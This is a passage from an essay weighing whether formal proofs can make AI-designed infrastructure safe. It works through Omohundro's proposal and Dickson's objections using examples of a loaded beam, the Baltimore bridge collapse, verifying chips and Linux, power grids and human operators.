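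Omohundro accepts that today's rules would not stop a powerful attacker, and proposes to prove safety against every action available to a defined class of attackers. One method is branch and bound, which divides the possible actions into groups and finds a worst case for each. Suppose somebody can put a 10-tonne machine, weighing about 100 kN, anywhere on the 6 m beam. Ignoring safety factors, the beam has 178 kNm of bending resistance left after carrying the floor itself. With the machine x metres from one wall, the extra moment is at most 100x(6 − x)/6. For each range, the checker uses the largest possible value of x and the largest possible value of 6 − x:

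| Position of the machine | Upper bound on the extra moment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m | 100 × 1 × 6 / 6 = 100 kNm | Safe |
| 1 to 2 m | 100 × 2 × 5 / 6 = 167 kNm | Safe |
| 2 to 3 m | 100 × 3 × 4 / 6 = 200 kNm | Undecided, so split |
| 2 to 2.5 m | 100 × 2.5 × 4 / 6 = 167 kNm | Safe |
| 2.5 to 3 m | 100 × 3 × 3.5 / 6 = 175 kNm | Safe |

The other half of the beam is symmetrical, so four safe ranges on each side cover infinitely many positions, which no number of load tests could do. But the proof doesn't cover two machines on the beam at once, or someone sawing through it. Everything an attacker can send to a program can often be listed completely, because it all arrives as bytes, but somebody has to think of the ways to attack a bridge.

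### Measuring the starting point

Dickson's second objection is that a prediction also needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions. In some systems, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, a ten-day forecast needs measurements about a thousand times more accurate than the forecast, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

This is a serious problem for a proof that an AI's action will have no harmful effects in a city a month later. It matters less for equipment that keeps taking measurements and correcting itself. The tank's certificate holds for any starting level between 150 and 250 cm, and most of an error in that level disappears within an hour because the error shrinks by 10% each minute. Engineers also choose designs that tolerate errors, such as a lower cut-off level to allow for an ageing sensor.

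The troublesome initial conditions in a structure are the hidden ones, such as a crack inside a weld. Engineers can prove that a bridge tolerates any crack up to a certain length, and then have inspectors look for longer ones. The guarantee holds only if the inspectors find every longer crack.

### Checking a proof about the world

A water company that receives a Lean file can check the proof on its own computer at any time. Dickson's third objection is that proofs about the physical world can't be checked this way. To check the claim that a tank is safe, someone has to visit the tank, and a visit last year is weak evidence of the sensor's condition today.

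Omohundro proposes making the physical evidence trustworthy too, by having sensors and robots record how each part was made, installed and maintained, in a form that nobody could secretly alter. Such records would make fraud harder and missed inspections easier to notice, but they can only establish what a sensor or an inspector reported.

Omohundro's example was the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit one of the bridge's piers, and the collapse killed six people. Critics doubted that anyone could have proved the ship safe. They argued that a proof based on a circuit diagram would leave out power supply failures, and that a proof at the level of atoms would be hopelessly difficult. One critic added that safe voyages also depend on managers, shipbuilders and crews not cutting corners on any of some 60,000 ships, and that a proof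 mostly helps the designer.

The US National Transportation Safety Board later traced the first blackout to a loose wire, which a badly placed label had kept from fitting fully into its terminal. This supports the critics, because a proof about the ship's electrical design would have assumed that the wire was connected. But the board also found that the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship strike was almost 30 times the accepted limit for critical bridges. American engineers had been able to calculate this risk since 1991, but nobody had done so for this bridge. Omohundro had conceded that engineers cannot prevent every physical failure, and wanted them to bound the probability of failure and limit the damage. That would have helped in Baltimore, though it depended more on calculating the risk and deciding to protect the piers than on formal proof.

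### Complete chips

A chip engineer who joined the same discussion in 2024 was sceptical even about the digital parts. The engineer said that chip designers could formally verify only small parts of a design, even though their field had decades of investment in verification, a strong incentive to find faults before manufacture, and a simpler problem than the physical world because it consists of ones and zeros. The engineer expected AI to advance faster than formal verification and recommended better testing.

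Some of those small parts were important. Intel's proofs covered the execution engine of a commercial processor by 2009. Aristotle's work for Tensordyne and DIII-D in 2026 suggests that AI has since made proof faster and extended it to organisations without Intel's resources. But no published result seems to cover the whole of a large commercial processor, including its caches, memory and timing. In the Edinburgh study, AI-written assertions missed most of the faults planted in a memory controller, which is only one part of such a chip.

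The objection matters less to a water company because a pump controller could use a small, formally verified processor like the one in the HARDENS reactor demonstration.

### Programs as large as Linux

Much of today's infrastructure runs on large general-purpose operating systems, which nobody designed with proof in mind. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay from before Anthropic's study of 123 libraries, estimates the cost of verifying them. The limited data, mostly from seL4, suggest that the length of a specification grows in proportion to the program, and the work of proof with the square of the specification. A program ten times as long would then take a hundred times the work. The essay optimistically assumes that seL4's 10,000 lines could have taken 8 person-years instead of 20. For the 40 million lines of Linux, that gives

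8 × (40,000,000 / 10,000)² = 128 million person-years

The essay estimated that AI would speed up the work perhaps 3 to 10 times over the next few years, and concluded that projects should stay well below 500,000 lines.

After Claude's no-crash proofs, that forecast of AI's effect looks too cautious for simple properties, but it is harder to judge for complete behaviour. Claude has since dealt with the Linux version of zlib, one of the essay's suggested targets, but a compression format is unusually well defined. Galois' *High Voltage* suggests how far off proofs of whole systems still are. It announces an attempt to verify the part of Linux that sets up connections for WireGuard, a system for private networks. That part is about 1,200 lines, or 0.003% of Linux, and Galois treats the attempt as a stress test that could fail.

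The square law also assumes that engineers verify a program as a single piece. At the essay's figure of 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, a million-line program would take 200,000 person-years. A hundred separate components of 10,000 lines would take 2,000, plus the work of proving that they fit together. Linux is hard to divide because most parts of its kernel can write to one another's memory. This supports Omohundro's point, in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to prove existing systems safe. Omohundro admits that replacing today's technology could be very difficult and might involve "great hardship and loss of life".

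Replacing unverified software is slow even when a proved program is ready. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but most companies kept using the unverified OpenSSL, partly because switching would have meant rewriting their own software. Operators of critical infrastructure are often reluctant to install even urgent security fixes.

A physical barrier can sometimes make a large proof unnecessary. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines formal methods with strict separation between parts of a data centre and with data diodes, devices that let information through in only one direction. A waterworks could use a diode to publish its level readings, and no command could physically travel back along the same cable. Even if the office computers had many bugs, an attacker would need another way to reach the control system.

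### Power grids

A grid combines programs with physics and with many independent companies. Its stability depends on thousands of quantities that change together. If a checker divided just 100 of them into 10 ranges each, it would have to check 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the method that worked for the beam can't work here unless the problem can be divided. Ammann doubts that anyone could directly prove that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The programme aims to have AI learn a certificate for each part, which engineers could then combine as they combine the components of a program.

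Even a perfect certificate would depend on how companies run their equipment. In April 2025 a blackout hit Spain and Portugal after voltages rose out of control. The Spanish government's investigation found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage, and that several power plants had done less to control it than the rules required. The electricity companies dispute their share of the blame. A proof of stability would probably have taken the plants' compliance as an environment assumption. Ammann's programme includes monitors that compare incoming measurements with the model. Such a monitor could have warned the operators that the plants were not responding as assumed, but they would still have needed enough time and spare equipment to act on the warning.

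Dickson's first and third objections therefore still apply to grids. The second is weaker because operators measure a grid continuously, but it still holds whenever a disturbance spreads faster than they can respond.

### People

None of the replies to Dickson provides a reliable model of human behaviour. The Millennium Bridge's engineers did not foresee the effect of a crowd walking across it. An operator who has seen ten false alarms may switch off the eleventh, and a world model would have to include that. Engineers can avoid some of the problem by assuming the worst, so that the pump stops regardless of what the operator does. But this also prevents an operator who has noticed a broken sensor from overriding the system.

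People also have to choose the requirement. When a grid runs short of power, its operators disconnect some districts to save the rest. An AI could prove that its plan never cuts off a hospital for more than a minute, but not that the hospital should come before the pumps that keep a neighbourhood from flooding. Ammann's programme funds research on how the people affected could settle such questions, and on what to do when they disagree.
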